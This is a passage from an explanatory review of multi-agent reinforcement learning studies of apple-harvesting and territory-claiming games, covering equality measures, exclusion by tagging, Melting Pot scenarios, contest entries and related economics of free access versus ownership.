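Walls could also produce inequality without tagging, for instance by making some agents walk farther to reach some apples. The map with extra entrances is some evidence against this, because it keeps most of the walls and its outcomes were more equal. However, the extra entrances also shorten the walk. A run of the basic map with tagging disabled would be a better check, but the researchers don't report one.

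### What an equality score of 0.5 means

Suppose four agents each hold a region and collect 100 apples, while the other eight collect 10 each. The group total is 480. Only pairs with one rich and one poor agent differ, each by 90 apples, and the formula counts each pair in both directions. The Gini coefficient is therefore

$$\frac{2 \times 4 \times 8 \times 90}{2 \times 12 \times 480} = \frac{5{,}760}{11{,}520} = 0.5$$

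Equality is one minus this, which is also 0.5.

Very different distributions can have the same equality score. Equality would again be 0.5 if six agents collected 80 apples each and six collected none, or if four agents collected 10 each and eight collected 1 each. A fall in equality therefore doesn't show how many agents were shut out or how much those agents still collected.

### Did the early leader stay ahead?

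Equality within an episode can be low even if a different agent earns the most each time. To check whether the same agent stayed ahead, Perolat and colleagues picked the top earner over the first 1,000 episodes on each map and tracked its rewards through the rest of training.

| Map | Entrances per region | Equality | Early leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | Lower | Lasted a long time, then disappeared |
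| Unequal | 1, with one richer region | Lower | Persisted |
| Extra entrances | 3 | Higher | None |
| No walls | Open | Higher | None |

The researchers attribute the leading agent's advantage to its having learned first how to keep others out. But they chose the leader by its reward, not its tagging, so it may have first gotten ahead for another reason. Picking the best of twelve agents also guarantees some early lead. The later episodes are more informative, and in those the leader kept an advantage only on the maps with single entrances.

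The map resets after every episode, so the leader did not inherit a region or a stock of apples. It had to get into a region and hold it again each time, and only what the agents had learned carried over. This may explain why the lead was temporary on the basic map. An agent that learned to hold a region later could still find one just as good. On the unequal map, a late learner could match the holder of the richest region only by displacing it. (The reward curves don't show which region each agent held, so this is only a plausible explanation.)

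A leader can also lose its lead while the group becomes less equal. In the example above, suppose only one agent holds a region and collects 100 apples, while the other eleven collect 10 each. Equality is then about 0.61. If three more agents learn to hold regions and also collect 100 each, the first no longer leads, but equality falls to 0.5 because the remaining eight still collect 10 each.

### Did the apples last longer behind walls?

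Perolat and colleagues report equality scores and reward curves for these four maps, but they plot sustainability only for the large open map, with and without tagging. The claim that exclusion restores the resource but increases inequality therefore combines results from different experiments. The resource recovered on the open map with twelve armed agents, where the researchers report no territories. The healthy territory appeared in the run with a single armed agent, whose advantage was built in. The walled maps made outcomes less equal among agents with the same abilities, but we don't know what happened to the apples there.

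The finding about inequality doesn't depend on the missing measurements. Apples plausibly lasted longer in guarded regions, since sole access makes restraint worthwhile and a lone agent did learn to harvest sustainably. An agent that took most of the rewards for a long time probably had a stock that lasted. But it could also have earned the most by stripping its region faster than others stripped theirs, and it may still have earned little if the total harvest was small.

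More importantly, these results don't show how much the group gained when equality fell. It may have harvested far more on the basic map than on the map without walls, or no more at all. Calculating efficiency and sustainability for the same runs would have settled this.

### Are excluded agents worse off than in a collapse?

Equality compares the agents with one another, but it also matters how much an excluded agent would have collected without exclusion. In the example, the eight poorer agents collect 10 apples each. If the resource would have collapsed without exclusion, leaving every agent with 5 apples, then exclusion has doubled the poorer agents' harvest, even though equality has fallen from 1 to 0.5. If every agent would have collected 20, exclusion has halved the poorer agents' harvest.

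Perolat and colleagues don't compare how an agent does when it is excluded with how it does in a collapse. In a collapse, each agent still gets some apples, because the group eats the ones that were there at the start. An agent shut out of a region loses its share of that region's initial apples and can't reach the ones that grow back. It could still get more than it would in a collapse if enough apples grow elsewhere, since agents that stay in their own regions don't compete for them. Otherwise, we should expect it to get less.

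The clearest recent figures come from *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, which reports the group's total return and the poorest agent's return in Commons Harvest with seven agents. Some learners are trained only on their own reward. Others are also rewarded when the rest of the group does well, based on either the others' observed rewards or estimates of them. The controls are selfish learners trained on a rescaled version of their own reward.

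| Type of learner | Group total | Poorest agent | Average step at which agents ate apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 211 | 27.9 | 46 |
| Selfish, with rescaled reward | 302 | 31.2 | 108 |
| Benevolent, estimating others' rewards | 416 | 8.5 | 195 |
| Benevolent, seeing others' rewards | 657 | 0.6 | 195 |

The selfish group used up its apples very early, but its members got almost equal shares, about 30 apples each. The benevolent agents that could see the others' rewards collected three times as many apples in total, but one of them took about 560 of the 657. The other six averaged about 16, roughly half of what each selfish agent got.

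This doesn't show what happens under forced exclusion. The beam in that study takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits, but it doesn't remove any agent. The dominant agent seems to have done better than the others because they willingly let it eat. The study shows that a group can conserve its apples and triple its harvest while most members end up poorer than in a collapse. This isn't inevitable, because the group with the rescaled reward harvested more than the selfish group and its poorest member also did slightly better.

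Other recent studies also find that higher yield sometimes comes with more equality and sometimes with less. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), every method reached high equality in Harvest, including two whose agents overharvested. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) compared three training methods. The method with the highest total harvest was not the most equal, but the least equal method had a much lower total. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, agents trained with a fairness objective mostly shared the apples more equally than the baselines did, and seemed to collect slightly more.

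Caftory and colleagues tested more directly whether a group has to give up equality for efficiency. They reproduced the 2017 collapse and recovery with deep Q-networks, but agents trained with proximal policy optimisation did not recover. They then replaced the reward for apples with one from a model that had learned which episodes scored better on a chosen measure. When the measure was efficiency alone, agents escaped the collapse, but in one version of the method equality steadily declined. When it was efficiency multiplied by equality, equality stayed high and efficiency was no lower. The group could therefore be both efficient and equal, but in this experiment an outside designer had to reward both.

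Multiplying a group's total by its equality score can also hide a loss for the poorest. *Phi-Actor-Critic* ranks methods by this product. The example group scores 480 × 0.5 = 240, the same as a group of twelve agents with 20 apples each, although eight of the twelve agents in the example group have only 10 apples each.

None of these studies appears to have varied how easily agents could keep each other out. The four-map experiment remains the main evidence that exclusion itself causes inequality.

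### Why users can lose from efficient ownership

Economists had asked much the same question about real commons. In *Free Access vs Private Ownership* (1974), Martin Weitzman argued that people who work on an open resource are worse off when an owner takes it over and manages it efficiently, unless they are compensated. *The distributive impact of privatization*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives a simpler version of his proof.

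The argument depends on the difference between average and marginal product. The average product is the total harvest divided by the number of people working. The marginal product is how much one more person adds to the total. On a crowded resource, the marginal product is lower than the average because each newcomer reduces what the others harvest.

As a simple example, suppose that when $L$ people fish in a lake, each catches $12 - L$ fish a day. People have other things to do, so more of them will come only if they earn more. For $L$ people to come, each must earn $L$ fish a day.

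Under free access, each person keeps what they catch, which is the average product. People keep arriving until

$$12 - L = L,$$

so six people fish and take home six fish each. An owner who hires workers looks at the marginal product instead. The total catch is $L(12 - L)$, which rises by $12 - 2L$ for each extra person. The owner hires until this equals the wage:

$$12 - 2L = L.$$

Now four people fish, for four fish each. They catch 32 in total, of which the workers receive 16 and the owner keeps 16.

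The workers now have fewer jobs, and each one pays less. Their total pay has fallen from 36 fish to 16, though part of that loss is offset by time they can now spend on other things. If we subtract the value of their time, their gain from fishing falls from 18 to 8. The owner gains 16, which is enough to compensate the workers fully for the 10 they have lost and still keep 6. Ownership makes the group as a whole better off, but the workers are poorer unless they are compensated. Weitzman concluded that workers without property may have good reason to oppose the change unless they get a "specific kickback".

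FAO notes that the users can all gain if they become the owners or receive the money from the sale of the rights. They lose if an outsider takes over and hires them, or if the state sells them the rights and keeps the proceeds. The argument also applies to common property, where a fixed group uses the resource without rules. The group's members earn at least as much as they would under free access, so they too lose from uncompensated private ownership.

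The commons game differs from Weitzman's model in two relevant ways. A territory holder doesn't hire anyone, so an excluded agent gets nothing from the guarded patch, not even a lower wage. But Weitzman's workers can leave when the catch gets too small, which limits how far their earnings fall, while the twelve agents have nowhere else to go and can keep harvesting until nothing is left. A collapse may therefore hurt the agents more than free access hurts the workers, so exclusion could more easily leave them better off. Weitzman's argument shows that a more productive resource is not enough to make the excluded better off, but it doesn't establish whether they were worse off in the 2017 experiment.

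Weitzman also found that free access leads people to overuse sites of average or better quality. De Meza and Gould's (1985) reply, *Free access vs private ownership*, showed that a poor site may attract either more or fewer people when access is free than when an owner charges for it. Private ownership could increase the use of poor sites because charges at the good sites push people towards them. Something similar may happen in the commons game, since agents that can't enter a guarded region have to harvest elsewhere. In the experiment with one armed agent, the other eleven stripped the rest of the map.

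A territory holder in the game might well have enough to compensate the others, since a lone agent out-harvested every larger group in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. But agents can't give each other apples, so the holder can compensate others only by letting them in.

### Taking turns

*Melting Pot 2.0* suggests that if agents took turns harvesting in its version of the game with guarded rooms, they could collect as much in total with less inequality. The researchers thought this would require substantial trust and had never seen agents learn it spontaneously.

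The 2017 agents would struggle to take turns with a patch. They have no memory and can't tell their rivals apart, so they can't track whose turn it is. They also discount future rewards, so an agent that gives up a patch for 200 steps values the first apple after its return at only about 0.13 of an apple now. An agent has no reason to give up a region in one episode for a turn in the next, since its estimates of future reward stop at the end of the episode. Even an agent that accepts taking turns does best to strip the patch just before handing it over, because someone else will get whatever grows afterwards.

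*Melting Pot 2.0* would not reward turn-taking anyway, as its researchers acknowledge, because it scores a group of trained agents by their average return, however they share it. A group in which four agents get 100 apples each and eight get 10 each scores the same as one in which all twelve get 40. For practical applications, the researchers suggest also measuring inequality among the unfamiliar agents that the trained ones play with.

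The 2017 equality measure has a different problem because it uses the returns from a single episode. If twelve agents rotate through four regions, with a different four inside in each episode, every episode gets an equality score of 0.5, but after three episodes each agent has collected 120 apples. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* avoids this by averaging each agent's return over many episodes before comparing the agents.

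Long-run averages can make access to a resource look fairer than it is. In *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained two to ten Q-learning agents to compete for a valuable resource that only one could use at a time. The agents scored well on the usual fairness measures, yet they often took turns much less well than agents acting at random. Their totals were similar, but some had to wait a long and unpredictable time for access.

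Sharing a role without agreeing on whose turn it is can also lower the group's return. In another game from *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, three of five agents have to pull a lever at the same moment, losing 1 point each, so that the other two can gain 10 each. Normally the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode. When each agent instead kept a record of past returns and gave less weight to its own gains if it had been ahead, the losses were spread across all five, but the group earned only about three quarters of the best possible total. Exactly three agents pulled the lever on the first step just 18% of the time, as expected if each had decided independently.

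## Can agents defend a territory against strangers, alone or in pairs?

The territories described so far formed among agents that had trained together, so a defender may have learned only how its particular rivals behave. Testing whether it can defend ground in general requires placing it among players it has never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes Melting Pot, a suite of games built for such tests. In two of the games, apples grow in rooms that players can defend. One agent can hold a room in the first game, but it takes two in the second.

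### Training with familiar players, testing with strangers

In Melting Pot, a substrate is a game's map and rules. Researchers can train a population of agents on a substrate for as long as they like, then test some of them in a scenario, which is the same substrate with a fixed set of unfamiliar co-players. The benchmark's designers trained these co-players, called bots, separately. Training ends before the test begins, so the agents being tested cannot train against the bots.

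The score is the trained agents' average reward, not counting apples that the bots collect. The trained agents outnumber the bots in some scenarios and are the minority in others.

For the first benchmark, Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, A3C, OPRE and V-MPO, for a billion steps each. Unlike the 2017 agents, these could remember what they had seen earlier in the episode. They also trained versions that shared their rewards equally across the group. For comparison, they scored an agent that acts at random and agents trained directly against the bots in a given scenario.

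### One entrance, one defender

In *Commons Harvest: Closed*, each room has a single entrance at the end of a corridor, like the regions on the most enclosed maps from 2017. An agent inside can tag intruders as they come down the corridor. It sees nine squares ahead and only one behind, but if it faces the corridor, no one can come up behind it. Unlike in Melting Pot's Territory games, no rule marks the room as the agent's own.

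*Melting Pot 2.0* describes defending a room as turning one hard group problem into several easier single-agent problems. Once an agent controls the only entrance, the room's apple stock depends almost entirely on that agent's harvesting, a problem that a lone learner had already mastered in 2017. Learning should also get easier, because the other agents' changing habits no longer affect how fast the room's apples disappear. However, the agent has to keep defending the room to maintain this separation, and guarding the corridor takes time away from harvesting.

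The newer version of the game has seven players, two of whom start inside. Its four scenarios vary the number of strangers and whether they tag:

- Two trained agents start inside and face five bots that never tag but strip any room they enter. The agents can block them fairly easily if they notice them in time.
- Five trained agents face two bots of the same kind. Two of the five start inside, and the other three are outside and may attack.
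- Two trained agents face five bots that tag, and that harvest sustainably if they gain control of a room.
- Five trained agents, again with three outside, face two of these tagging bots.

A bot that never tags can't remove the defender, but it can ruin the apple stock. A tagging bot can take over the room and keep its apples growing, which harms the defender but not the resource. The defender then has to return through the corridor, usually past the bot that tagged it. The rules therefore favour whichever agent is inside, and the defender can lose that advantage to a single successful tag.

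### How well the agents held up

Leibo and colleagues published scores for an earlier, sixteen-player version. Its bots tag other players and usually harvest sustainably if they control an entrance. The table gives the average number of apples per trained agent.

| Players in the test | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | V-MPO, shared reward | Trained on the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 familiar | 50.6 | 52.9 | 99.4 | 26.1 | – |
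| 14 familiar, 2 strangers | 48.3 | 47.6 | 96.8 | 26.0 | 36.1 |
| 10 familiar, 6 strangers | 42.5 | 37.0 | 91.4 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| 4 familiar, 12 strangers | 44.0 | 34.4 | 81.2 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Even when strangers made up three quarters of the group, the selfish agents collected 65% to 87% as much as they did among familiar players, so what they had learned did not depend much on knowing their rivals. Each algorithm had only one training run on this game, so the differences between algorithms may be partly luck.

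Agents sometimes did worse with copies of themselves than with strangers. When the researchers filled all sixteen places with the same policy, A3C's average fell to 29.0 and V-MPO's to 78.5. One possible reason is that some agents in the original groups had learned to fight for a room while others had learned to go elsewhere, so identical agents got in each other's way.

The selfish agents did far worse on the open map. Although they could tag each other there too, each collected only about 16 apples after a billion steps of training, compared with 30 for agents acting at random, so this benchmark shows no sign of the 2017 recovery. If the open and closed maps start with similar numbers of apples, much of the harvest in the rooms must have regrown. Leibo and colleagues say that agents in Closed reliably learn to harvest sustainably. This partly fills the gap left by the 2017 experiment with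 walled maps, which didn't report how long the apples lasted, although it is the designers' description and not a measurement of the stock.

Sharing rewards raised V-MPO's average among familiar players from 16 to 66 on the open map but lowered it from 99 to 26 in the closed rooms. When sixteen agents share the reward for every apple, each gets the same amount whoever eats it, so an agent has less reason to strip a patch or keep others out. On the open map, the weaker incentive to strip patches would matter most. In the rooms, agents that don't defend an entrance may lose it to strangers that do, which would explain the fall to 4.7 among twelve tagging bots.

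Agents that had trained from the beginning against twelve tagging bots collected nothing (the zero in the last column), whereas agents that had trained among equals did well against the same bots. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, too, agents trained on the scenario with two tagging visitors did no better than random. The designers note that skilled bots can make a task too hard for a beginner. A beginner that never gets past a competent defender earns no reward for approaching a room, so it has nothing to learn from. When all the agents start as beginners, some of them will get in. Established defenders may therefore keep newcomers from learning how to compete, as well as keeping them away from the apples.

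These results don't directly show how many rooms the agents held. An average of 81.2 among four agents could mean that each collected about 81 apples, or that one collected about 325 and the others none. The average also doesn't show how many strangers got in. Leibo and colleagues suggest also recording the bots' returns to detect harm to outsiders. In this game, a high return for the trained agents and a low one for the bots would be much better evidence of exclusion than the main score.

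The first scenario in *Melting Pot 2.0* comes closest to isolating defence. Both trained agents start inside, so neither has to win a room, and the strangers can't tag them. Even there, a low score could mean an agent let intruders in or ate its own apples too fast. In the scenarios with five trained agents, the average score also includes the three that start outside, so a defender that shuts them out may lower their scores while raising its own.

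### Two entrances, two defenders

In *Commons Harvest: Partnership*, each room has a second entrance. An agent facing one entrance can't see the other, so it needs a partner to guard the second. Each partner has to rely on the other to guard its entrance and to leave enough apples for more to grow.

The second requirement is harder than it may seem. Take the earlier patch of five apple spots, with three apples standing. Under Melting Pot's regrowth rule, each empty spot refills with a chance of 0.025 per step, so the patch produces 0.05 apples per step. For an agent that has the patch to itself and eats only the new apples, that is worth 4.95 apples now, as in the earlier calculation without intruders. Eating the three standing apples instead is worth just under 3, so it should leave them. If a partner takes half of the new apples, leaving them is worth only about 2.5. An agent that can grab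 all three while its partner is busy at the other door now does better to strip the patch, even if the partner would never have touched them. (A denser patch would give different numbers.)

Leibo and colleagues knew from preliminary work that the best agents of the time had great difficulty learning this kind of trust. This made the game a useful test, but a scenario that measures whether an agent can work with a trustworthy partner has to include one, and they didn't know how to train such a partner.

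The designers drew an invisible line down the middle of each room. During training, the bots lost reward whenever they crossed it, and they learned to treat it much like a wall. Each half of the room then had one entrance and one harvester, as in Closed, where agents already learned to guard the door and spare the apples. The designers removed the penalty for the tests, but the bots kept to their own side. An agent that shares a room with one of these "good partner" bots has a partner that guards its own door and never takes apples from the other half.

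The bots had learned a boundary rather than trust, and their designers said the bots would not really understand trust. In the example above, the boundary leaves each patch to a single harvester again, which raises the value of sparing its apples from 2.5 to 4.95. A bot doesn't need to judge whether its partner will hold back, because the partner harvests elsewhere. It may not have needed its partner's help with defence during training either, since an intruder that had learned the same boundary would have stayed in the other half.

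Researchers could test whether a bot trusts its partner by having the partner leave its door or start eating on the wrong side of the line. A bot that trusted its partner should then behave differently. If it carried on as before, it would only be following a habit that happens to suit a reliable partner.

Still, the method got two agents to share a room. They could do this without communicating, remembering past favours or caring about each other's rewards, but they needed a line that both respected, which the designers had to supply and enforce. We can't tell from the experiment whether agents could come up with such a line themselves.

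### What the partnership scores measure

In the Partnership environment of *Melting Pot 2.0*, two of the seven players start inside the room. A tagged player never reappears there and has to pass a guarded corridor to get back in. The five scenarios place trained agents with good partners, with aggressive bots that harvest sustainably but lack trust, or with bots that never tag and overharvest. The hardest test of trust puts one trained agent among six good partners, so it has to cooperate with a stranger. In three other scenarios, both players who start inside come from the trained population and only need to trust each other.

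The published numbers again come from the sixteen-player version, where the agents had to reach a room before they could defend it. The tagging bots in that version overharvest and are poor partners.

| Players in the test | A3C | V-MPO | V-MPO, shared reward | Trained on the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 familiar | 19.5 | 21.1 | 45.3 | – |
| 12 familiar, 4 good partners | 19.0 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 19.0 |
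| 8 familiar, 8 good partners | 17.7 | 28.3 | 12.5 | 24.7 |
| 4 familiar, 12 good partners | 17.3 | 35.1 | 4.6 | 44.0 |
| 14 familiar, 2 taggers | 23.9 | 24.8 | 49.5 | 20.5 |
| 10 familiar, 6 taggers | 36.2 | 38.7 | 52.1 | 33.7 |
| 4 familiar, 12 taggers | 71.6 | 102.4 | 52.6 | 224.4 |

Among familiar players in Partnership, the selfish agents collected only about 20 apples each, compared with 50 to 100 in Closed. Sharing rewards now helped. The maps may differ in other ways, but we would expect these results if selfish agents can hold a room alone and struggle to hold one together. *Melting Pot 2.0*, which averaged three training runs, also found that agents with shared rewards did best in Partnership overall.

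The scenarios with strangers are harder to interpret. The selfish agents got their highest scores when four of them were placed among twelve taggers, although Leibo and colleagues had expected this scenario to offer the worst prospects, since the four would rarely find each other and could do little better than eat quickly. Sixteen A3C agents collected about 312 apples between them, and four among twelve taggers collected about 286. The average per agent therefore rose from 19.5 to 71.6 mainly because fewer agents shared a similar harvest, which could happen if the bots ate very little. The higher score is no evidence of better defence. The four agents that had trained on this scenario collected almost 900 apples, so a much larger harvest was possible.

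Agents with shared rewards did best among familiar players but collected fewer than five apples each among twelve "good partners". These bots cooperate with whoever holds the other half of their room but tag anyone who tries to enter through their door. When most of the sixteen players are such bots, they may fill the rooms first and shut out the agents under test. A low score may then reflect a failure to get into a room and be a poor measure of trust. *Melting Pot 2.0* reduces this problem by starting a trained agent inside a room.

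Closed would also be a useful test for language models. In *OpenSocialJax*, most of the strongest model's agents stopped waiting for apples to regrow because they expected rivals to take whatever they spared. An agent that could hold a room alone would not have that reason to overharvest. If it still stripped the room, the threat from rivals could not fully explain its overharvesting.

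## What happens when the game records who owns what?

In the Partnership game, the designers had to supply the line that divided a room, but in Melting Pot's three Territory games, agents mark the lines themselves, each claiming pieces of wall by painting them its own colour. A claimed piece of wall then rewards only its owner, wherever the owner is. In the commons game, by contrast, an agent gets nothing from an apple unless it reaches the apple before its rivals.

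The three games differ in where the agents start. In *Territory: Open*, nine agents start close together in an open space, some distance from the walls, which are unevenly spread across the map. In *Territory: Rooms*, each of the nine starts in its own room. *Melting Pot 2.0* added *Territory: Inside Out*, where five agents start around the outside of a maze and claim walls as they move towards the middle.

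### How a claim works

Walls start out grey, and agents can't walk through them. An agent claims a square of wall by touching it or by firing a claiming beam, which is separate from the tagging beam. The claiming beam reaches two squares and passes through the first, so one shot can colour both sides of a double wall, including the side that faces a neighbour. Leibo and colleagues note that the neighbour might reasonably see this as somewhat aggressive, though less so than tagging. After a delay, the claim becomes active and yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 at each step.

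Another agent can paint over a claim. The game records who painted a square last, which need not be the agent that claimed it first. In the 2.0 version, repainting a square also restarts the delay before it yields reward. If two neighbours take turns repainting a square every 20 steps, neither will ever get a reward from it.

Tagging a square of wall twice permanently destroys it and leaves floor that any agent can cross. An agent removed by tagging stays out until the end of the episode, rather than for 25 steps as in the commons game, and all its walls turn grey again. The tagger gets no special right to those walls, so neighbours that took no risk may colour some of them first, perhaps without leaving their own rooms.

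Two of these rules changed between versions. In the 2021 version, a claim took 100 steps to become active and one hit removed an agent. *Melting Pot 2.0* cut the delay to 25 steps and required two hits. *Territory*, the manual page for a 2026 port of the games to another software library, follows the 2.0 rules and specifies that the first hit freezes its target. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes the same freeze in Inside Out.

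A square claimed with 1,000 steps left is active for 900 of them under the 2021 rules, so it yields an average total reward of 900 × 0.01 = 9. Rewards are random, with a standard deviation of about 3 in the total. The shorter delay in the 2.0 rules raises the average only to 9.75, but it matters much more to an agent that discounts future rewards. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Leibo and colleagues used to train their agents, a new claim is worth about twice as much under the 2.0 rules.

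| | 2021 rules | 2.0 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before a claim pays | 100 steps | 25 steps |
| Hits needed to remove an agent | 1 | 2 |
| Average total from a square claimed with 1,000 steps left | 9 | 9.75 |
| Value of that claim when made, discounted at 0.99 per step | 0.37 | 0.78 |

In the Territory games, collecting reward from a wall doesn't use it up. An active square gives reward at the same rate however many squares its owner holds, and leaving it unclaimed doesn't make it more productive later. Agents therefore can't overharvest, and can reduce the resource only by destroying walls, so the games test whether agents respect each other's claims, not whether they conserve a resource. A game that kept the regrowth rule for apples but rewarded only the agent that had claimed the patch could test both, by showing whether a recorded claim is enough to make an agent leave the last apple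 uneaten.

### Why peace starts easily in Rooms, and how it can collapse

In Rooms, each agent can claim the walls around it without meeting the others, so the map already suggests how to divide the walls. In Inside Out, the agents quickly run into each other and have to settle their borders without communicating. They can't memorise a division, because the maze changes from one episode to the next.

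Without rooms to suggest each agent's share, who gets to a wall first may matter more. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) trained independent Q-learners in a game adapted from Territory. One agent's goal was to make a claim before its rival made any, and it succeeded in about 92% of test episodes. The goal depended only on who claimed first, so the success rate doesn't show whether the claim lasted.

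To see what an invasion costs, suppose two neighbours in Rooms each hold 20 active squares with 800 steps left. (The number of squares is invented.) If they leave each other alone, each can expect 20 × 800 × 0.01 = 160. Now one of them breaks through a double wall, which destroys one square on each side. Within 25 steps it removes the neighbour and recolours that agent's remaining 19 squares. Under the 2.0 rules, these start paying it another 25 steps later, with 750 steps left. The invader can then expect

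$$19 \times 8 + 19 \times 7.5 = 294.5$$

The invader has gained 134.5 and the neighbour has lost 160, so most of the neighbour's loss has gone to the invader. Of the remaining 25.5, 16 comes from the two destroyed squares and the rest from the time when the recoloured squares gave no reward to anyone.

But if the invader loses the fight at the start, it gives up the 160 it could have earned at home. Invading is worthwhile only if the invader's chance of winning is above 160/294.5, or about 54%. An agent facing an equal opponent should stay home, especially since a defender can wait by the gap and probably has better odds. With a discount factor of 0.99, the invader needs a 66% chance of winning, and with the older 100-step delay it needs 82%. A long delay therefore protects existing claims, because captured walls take so long to start producing reward.

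Once a neighbour has left its room, another agent can enter and recolour the walls without a fight, so invading is worthwhile even for an agent that would never attack a defended room. But the invader leaves its own room unguarded, so the next neighbour can invade it the same way. Leibo and colleagues use this to explain why one greedy agent can set off a wider conflict. In the 2026 port, the Rooms map also wraps around at its edges, so no room has a safe outer side.

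As the conflict spreads, removing agents may cause a larger loss than destroying walls. In the example, the two destroyed squares account for a loss of 16. Removing an agent leads to a loss of 160 if nobody reclaims its 20 squares for the remaining 800 steps.

### Aggressive, inactive and tolerant neighbours

The scenarios in *Melting Pot 2.0* place trained agents among unfamiliar bots that treat claims in different ways. All three games have a scenario where one aggressive bot joins a group of trained agents, and another where a lone trained agent faces only aggressive bots. The aggressive bots got no reward for tagging, but they were trained alongside bots that did, so they learned to fight while still trying to earn from walls. The trained agents have to defend themselves in Rooms, but in the other two games they may do better to flee to unclaimed walls.

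Other scenarios use bots that do nothing. If one of the nine agents in Rooms is inactive, any neighbour can easily remove it and take its room. This could upset a peaceful division, since the agent that takes the room may have more wall than it can guard and tempt others to invade. The trained agents might score well because they coped with this, or merely because they never noticed the inactive bot. The designers therefore also put one trained agent among eight inactive bots. If agents score well in the first scenario but fail to expand in the second, they probably didn't notice the inactive bot in the first.

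Only Inside Out has tolerant bots, which claim moderate territories and mostly leave others alone. The designers consider tolerance a good strategy when one of these bots joins four trained agents. But they point out that a single trained agent among four tolerant bots can do well by claiming a large territory, so that scenario rewards the agent for exploiting its neighbours' restraint.

### Rooms in the Melting Pot Contest

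*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that used Rooms as one of its four games. Entrants could practise on four public Rooms scenarios, two with aggressive bots and two with inactive ones. The final used 51 unseen scenarios across the four games, with 80 episodes of each. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best baseline from *Melting Pot 2.0*. But the final ranking averages results across all four games, and the top two teams did very well in some and badly in others, so it doesn't reliably show who played Rooms best.

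The winning team, Marlshmallows, used hand-written rules instead of learning. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its agents began each episode of Rooms by turning and firing the claiming beam in a fixed sequence. They treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a stranger. They then took walls that were unclaimed or belonged to strangers, and from step 70 they broke through walls to reach more. They also hunted any strangers they could get to. They retreated after taking a hit, which makes sense only under the newer rule that removing an agent takes a second hit.

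Another leading team, rookie, had its agents first colour only the middle of each wall so that they could recognise one another. Agents in both teams used the claiming action to identify teammates. They respected teammates' claims and ignored those of strangers, but this behaviour was programmed rather than learned.

A third team, monkey_king, wrote rules that were more defensive at first. For 35 steps, an agent painted its own walls without colouring the neighbours' side, and then it stood guard in the middle of the room. If a neighbour painted over its walls, the agent recoloured them and painted the neighbour's side too. If someone damaged a wall, the agent waited there and tagged the intruder only after the intruder had come through. From step 100 the agent also took unclaimed walls next door, and from step 200 it invaded a neighbouring room if most of the walls there were unclaimed.

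Trivedi and colleagues show one episode in which two agents from the same team remove the only stranger and then share the territory. Teams with high scores often left strangers with low rewards, and the problem was worse among teams with hand-written rules. The scoring encouraged this because it counted only the rewards of a team's own agents. In the earlier example, the invasion reduced the two neighbours' combined reward by 25.5, but it would have raised the total for the invader's team by 134.5 if the victim had been a stranger. The organisers concluded that using several measures of group welfare would have done more to prevent such behaviour.

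MeltingTeam, one team that did train its agents, had the opposite problem. In Rooms, it struggled most to get agents to break through walls and enter other rooms, and under some training settings they never left their own. This is understandable because an agent has to hit the same wall twice to get out, which earns no reward, may destroy a square that was giving it reward, and exposes it to attack before any new claim starts to produce reward.

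The team solved this by training in stages. First, a single agent learned to explore among eight inactive players, with extra reward for claiming walls. A second learner then joined, and both also received extra reward for tagging others. Another team, Tess-v1, gave its learners 1 point for removing an agent and 0.75 for capturing a wall, and subtracted only 0.05 for destroying a wall.

MeltingTeam's agents readily stayed in their own rooms, and the team had to teach them to invade. The agents may never have discovered that leaving could increase their reward, so staying doesn't show that they respected their neighbours' claims. Researchers could test this by starting each episode with a gap in every wall. If the agents still kept to their own rooms after many episodes of training, the difficulty of breaking out could no longer explain why they stayed.

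## How much of the result depends on what the beam does?

MeltingTeam's agents rarely invaded, because breaking out of a room took two hits on the same wall and earned nothing at first. Aggression was much easier in the 2017 commons game, where one shot could remove a rival many squares away with no direct penalty to the shooter. A critic could therefore argue that the agents merely learned to use a tool the designers had built for exclusion, and never discovered exclusion themselves.

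This is partly true by construction, because on open ground an agent can't keep a rival off a patch without some way to remove or repel it. But we can't tell from the criticism which properties of the beam the results depend on. Researchers who rebuilt the game after 2017 gave the beam quite different effects, so we can make some comparisons.

### What a hit does in each game

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) made the biggest change a year later in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replacing the time-out with a fine. A hit takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter, and the target stays in play. An apple is still worth 1 point. *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same amounts for the open-source version of Harvest that Vinitsky and colleagues released in 2019, so studies that use that code unchanged test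 fines rather than time-outs.

HarvestPatch, a variant with separate patches of apples, has a version with each kind of beam. In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, a hit fines the target. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), a hit removes the target for 50 steps.

In Allelopathic Harvest, agents eat berries and can replant them in other colours. A berry ripens faster when more plants share its colour. The version in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) has the longest time-out of all, 200 steps. In the later Melting Pot version, a first hit only freezes the target and marks it as punished, and a second hit soon afterwards removes it. Ripening depends on the colours planted, not on how many berries the agents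 have eaten, so neither version could show a depleted stock recovering.

| Game | Effect on the agent hit | Cost or limit for the shooter |
|---|---|---|
| Commons game, Perolat and colleagues | Out of play for 25 steps | Time only |
| Harvest, Hughes and colleagues | Loses 50 points | 1 point per hit |
| HarvestPatch, *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* | Loses 50 points | 1 point |
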